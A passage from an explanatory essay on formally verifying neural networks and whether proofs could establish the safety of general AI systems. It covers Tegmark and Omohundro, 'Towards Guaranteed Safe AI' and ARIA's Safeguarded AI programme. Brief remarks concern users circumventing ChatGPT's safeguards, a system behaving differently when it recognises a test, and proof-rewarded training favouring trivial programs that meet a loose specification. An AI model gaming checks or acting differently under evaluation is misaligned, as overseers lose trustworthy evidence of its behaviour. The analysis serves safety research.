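|---|---|---|
| If the specification network recognises a class, the tested network gives that class | Violated, apart from one timeout | Proved for all networks |
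| If the image resembles the training data, the tested network is confident in its answer | Violated | Violated |
| Two networks have almost the same outputs for every image | Violated | Violated |

Xie and colleagues think the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images had a low resolution, 16 × 16 pixels. Another possible explanation is that some specification networks rarely or never detected their sign. An "if" statement is true when its condition is never met, so a specification network that always output "no" would make the first property true for any steering or sign-recognition network.

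The second property illustrates another risk. Xie and colleagues describe it as requiring a correct classification with high confidence, but their formula requires only high confidence, so a network that was confidently wrong would satisfy it.

Proofs of this kind show that two networks agree, so a proof still succeeds if both overlook stop signs with stickers on them. If they disagree on an image, somebody has to look at it and decide which network is wrong. The image may not show anything recognizable, because the verifier searches every possible combination of pixel values. When Xie and colleagues checked a network's confidence over that whole space, the counterexamples were often random noise.

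The second property deals with this by adding an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical images and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the property applies only to images whose reconstruction is close to the original. The counterexamples then looked much more like digits. But what counts as typical also depends on the autoencoder's training, and the autoencoder has no specification of its own.

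### Learning the specification from the network

In their two papers, Geng and colleagues look for the definition inside the network they want to verify. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same ReLUs, even when their pixels differ greatly. In the 2022 paper, the team recorded which ReLUs were active for at least 99% of the training images of a digit, and which were active for at most 1%. An image follows the resulting activation pattern if it activates every ReLU in the first group and none in the second.

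Researchers used Marabou to prove that a network with four layers of 256 ReLUs classifies every possible image following the pattern for 1 as a 1. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%). They believed this was the first proof to cover a substantial share of unseen test images.

A looser pattern, listing only the ReLUs that behave identically for every training image of a 1, matches 99% of those test images. But it also matches images that the network classifies as other digits, even within a distance of 0.2 from a single training image.

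For the small colour photographs in CIFAR10, the team could only combine patterns with local neighbourhoods. They succeeded for three of seven images at a radius of 0.12, ten times the original. Each proof excluded only one of the nine possible wrong answers.

The 2024 paper presents methods for finding patterns with as few ReLUs as possible. The basic method removes one ReLU from the list, reruns the verifier, and keeps the shorter list if the proof still succeeds.

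| Digit | ReLUs in the pattern, before and after | Test images covered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751, 480 | 71.5%, 98.8% |
| 1 | 745, 491 | 70.1%, 98.6% |
| 4 | 712, 506 | 75.2%, 97.5% |

This is far better coverage than local robustness achieves, but the proof shows that the network outputs "1" whenever certain ReLUs match a given pattern of active and inactive states. It doesn't show that the image is a 1, and some patches of noise may match the pattern too. If somebody had swapped the labels 1 and 7 before training, the same method could have produced an equally valid proof with the labels exchanged.

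Running the network on a new image gives us its answer. If the image fits the pattern, we also know that it has something in common with most training images of that digit, and that the network gives the same answer for everything else that shares it. This could help determine when a system should hand over to a person. We still have to count correct answers on labelled images to know how often the network is right.

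Geng and colleagues also applied the idea to ACAS Xu, where one can see the region a pattern is supposed to describe. They took the states in a head-on encounter for which the network advises "weak left". The best learned pattern covered 32.4% of that region, compared with 4.2% for local neighbourhoods of three points. For VGG-19, a much larger image-recognition network, they estimated patterns over 8,192 ReLUs but could not verify them.

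### Guarantees that hold with a probability

People can recognise pedestrians without being able to define them. A tester can therefore draw images at random, ask people to label them, and count the network's mistakes. Each label specifies the correct answer for one image. From the number of mistakes, the tester can calculate a standard statistical bound on the network's error rate for images drawn in the same way.

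Conformal prediction uses a similar idea to bound a network's outputs. Suppose we run a network on 999 random inputs and record how far each output lies from some predicted value. If we draw one more input in the same way, the probability that its output lies further away than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on the network's size or internal workings. The developers of the verifier NNV say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that their version scales better to large networks and inputs, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

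A small probability can still mean many failures. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% would allow 108 wrong answers in that time. These errors might also come one after another, because successive images of the same pedestrian are nearly identical.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) replaces the camera with an image generator (a GAN) and combines it with statistical bounds. The resulting guarantees cover the whole set of starting states, but they are partly probabilistic and depend on the generator, which so far produces only greyscale images at a fairly low resolution.

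A bound estimated from images of sunny streets in one city doesn't apply to images of foggy streets in another, or to images that an attacker has altered. Proofs of local robustness can cover an attacker's small changes, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images for which a network is both right and provably robust. Very low failure rates are expensive to establish because every test image needs a reliable label. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector fails on fewer than one image in a million, a tester has to run it on about three million independent images and find no mistakes.

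## Could a proof show that a general AI system is safe?

A pedestrian detector has one task, even if nobody can define it precisely. A general AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that carries out projects on a computer, does whatever its users ask, and whether an output causes harm often depends on how people use it. Some researchers still want developers to prove that such systems are safe, and a few believe that only a proof would be enough.

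### The case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. It starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The checker for the proof language MetaMath is only 300 lines long, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof. An AI system can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes.

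People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. They would check the proof with simple software and run the program only if the proof is valid. George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending it to hardware, so that computer chips would not run code without a proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without one.

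They also argue that only proof can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful hostile system may find. But the violation may be possible only in a situation that the axioms allow and the real world does not. In practice, it is also hard to tell whether no proof exists or nobody has found one yet. For example, Reluplex ran out of time on property 1 for four ACAS Xu networks, but later tools proved that all four satisfy it.

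### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of methods. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. A guarantee in this sense requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

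The closed-loop analyses of ACAS Xu already have this form. Bak and Tran's world model described the motion of two aircraft under five favourable assumptions. Their specification prohibited near mid-air collisions, and their verifier was the backward search.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
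|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
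| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But a system can be unsafe even when its world model and verifier both have high grades. Property 3 of ACAS Xu arguably reaches level 5 for the world model, because it holds however the aircraft move afterwards. A sound proof of it reaches level 9 for the verifier. Yet the network can still turn the aircraft the wrong way, because the property only forbids the advisory "clear of conflict".

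The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and they give a simple formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and 7.5% for 30 days. The real system may be much safer, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They would also monitor it for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Someone still has to estimate ε, which can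 only be done by observing the real world.

### Biology, measurements and people

Many of the dangers that proponents want to exclude involve living things, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how living things behave. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a DNA synthesiser should not operate without a proof of safety, but biologists can't calculate from a DNA sequence alone what a new virus would do to a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

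Proponents can answer by trying to prove a narrower claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A programmer could list forbidden sequences and prove that the control software rejects every order containing one of them. That proof wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list, or one altered just enough to avoid a match. They also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, but this again requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

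Even complete rules would not be enough without data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that we can't determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would represent this uncertainty in the model and make the proof cover it. Reachability analyses do something similar when they start from a box of possible aircraft positions. But more uncertainty makes the proof harder to complete, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they allowed for errors in the measured position.

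Dalrymple and colleagues treat people in a similar way. The model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to check each possibility. This works for the pilot of an intruder aircraft, whose turn rate is limited, but less well for a chatbot's users. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the model includes users who want to poison someone, the answer fails a specification that nobody may come to harm, but leaving them out means the proof assumes that the people it should protect against don't exist.

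Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This is probably the least pressing objection. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them.

They also have two general replies to the complaint that the world is too complex. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. That is true, but the written assumptions can still be wrong. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But causing harm can take much less knowledge than ruling it out. A poisoner needs to know only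 one substance that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every substance the system might recommend.

### From the proof to the machine

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: what should always be true, the specification that is supposed to ensure it, the implementation, and reality. A mistake can enter between each level and the next, and ACAS Xu has all three gaps. The system is meant to avoid collisions, but the ten specifications from 2017 don't state that aim. The verifier checks a function on real numbers, while the aircraft runs a program that rounds them. In reality, a pilot may also react three seconds late.

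He thinks adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather have researchers list the threats they fear and explain why each one would or would not be a problem. The two approaches overlap, since researchers building a world model also have to specify which threats it includes. Writing the model formally can reveal more than a list does. For example, Bak and Tran's search found a kind of collision that their random simulations had missed.

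A proof about a device also describes a design, and the physical device may differ from it because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sealed hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Such hardware would need its own proof and tests, and probably regular inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their chips.

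Hatfield-Dodds also considers the networks far too large to verify with current tools. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, and he says the tools can't usefully handle anything close to that size. An AI developer could wait for better tools or build a system that is easier to verify, but neither would help if verification were impossible in principle.

### Is verification impossible in principle?

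Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure can always avoid certifying a misaligned system, always avoid rejecting an aligned one, and finish in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the system's size. This applies at least to systems that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. "Aligned" here means that a system scores high enough on some mathematical measure of good behaviour. Agarwal gives two arguments, one from complexity and one from statistics.

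For ReLU networks, the complexity argument relies on the NP-completeness of verification. For systems that can carry out any computation, it relies on Rice's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that real language models have limited memory and precision, so the NP-completeness result applies to them and Rice's theorem does not.

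Both results concern a procedure that must work for every system, but a developer needs a proof about only one. Verifiers have answered every ACAS Xu query in the competition benchmark, although the general problem is NP-complete. Programmers have also proved particular programs correct, despite Rice's theorem. A developer can also choose a design that is easy to verify and abandon any system for which the proof fails. The developer will sometimes reject a safe system, which costs money but harms nobody. Agarwal agrees that a method can have any two of the virtues, and lists Reluplex as sound and complete but potentially slow.

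The statistical argument uses a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input x, a number from 0 to 1, is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is between those values, so a verifier that tests only other inputs can't tell them apart. For any finite set of tests, there is a similar pair that gives the same outputs on every test.

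This argument is sound for testing but not for verification in general, because it assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by running it on inputs. A verifier that reads the weights can immediately tell the two systems apart, since θ is 0.04 in one and 0.06 in the other. The proof about the small three-ReLU network also used the weights, along with three test values.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, and tried to prove that its output stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The verifier used a simple form of bound propagation, which is sound but not complete. It succeeded on a box covering 49% of the region but gave no answer for boxes covering 64% or more. This limit comes from the method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 ReLUs divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces, which a complete verifier could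 check one by one. That might show that the property is false, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

The theorems therefore don't rule out a proof about a particular AI system. They also assume that a mathematical definition of alignment already exists, and producing one may be the hardest part.

### Proving the product instead of the network

Proof-carrying code is appealing because people can check a program without understanding the neural network that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro find the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, and they expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks. Instead, these systems would be ordinary verified code running algorithms that neural networks had discovered.

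There is good evidence that verified code can withstand attack. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme plan from May 2026, cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes that AI will change this.

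The user still has to write the specification. Suppose an AI system writes a sorting program and proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this specification. The user also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but a web browser or a payment system needs many more, and an omission is harder to notice.

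Mathematics works the same way. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a mathematician can rely on the result without trusting the person or AI system that found it. But somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that a − b is at least zero for all natural numbers a and b, although this is false for ordinary subtraction.

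David Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. This removes one way of cheating, but a training process that rewards every accepted proof would also reward the program that returns an empty list. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with AI systems helping to find omissions.

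A proof about the product also doesn't verify the AI system that produced it. The system could write a verified firewall and still give someone dangerous advice. Dalrymple and colleagues would limit this risk by training the proof-writing system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only on a theorem prover. That restriction makes sense for a specialised tool, but it would remove most of a general assistant's uses.

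Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written or extracted code at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a system that only gives answers won't stay that way for long, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and send each answer to a robot.

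### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director, and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

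Both aims have changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to tools that such models could use. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, writes that countries are now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes.

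Its results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, meant to produce a common definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In mid-2026, the programme was still building the tools and inviting teams to verify security-critical software or attack the results. Researchers on one applied project have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

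A firewall suits this approach because people can write down which connections it must block. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems do more of the proving. The programme is funding ways for people to examine them. But showing that a firewall meets its specification gives little evidence that the AI system that wrote it is safe.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

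Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, might make networks easier to verify. In the small three-ReLU network, knowing the order in which the nodes switch on reduced the number of cases to check from eight to four. A better understanding of a large network might remove far more cases.

Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks to pick the largest of a few numbers, then used their understanding of how the networks worked to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Small errors without any recognisable structure were a serious obstacle, because a proof has to allow for the worst way they could add up, even if an explanation leaves them out.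 The task also had an exact specification, since the correct answer was always the largest number in the list.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to go further and extract a network's whole algorithm as code that a verifier can check. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as an alternative to modelling the world, but suspect extracting the algorithm will often be harder. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a good strategy for playing it.

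### What developers rely on instead

A safety case for an advanced AI system is an assurance case, like the one Damour and colleagues wrote for their ACAS Xu networks. One published template, cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), uses an "inability" argument that the system isn't capable of causing harm through cyberattacks. This argument depends on tests of what the system can do, and it fails once a system is capable enough to cause that harm.

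For systems capable of harm, the evidence of safety is mostly about how they behave. Agarwal lists the current methods as benchmark scores, audits, scores from models of human preferences, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these depend on which inputs someone chose to try. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT's safeguards went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around them within a day of its release. Tests are even less informative if a system can recognise them and behave differently from how it would in use.

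A proof could replace testing for some steps of a safety case. If the case depends on an AI system having no access to certain files or networks, engineers can specify that restriction exactly and verify the software that enforces it. They would still need other evidence that the system can't do serious harm through the access it does have, including its conversations with people.
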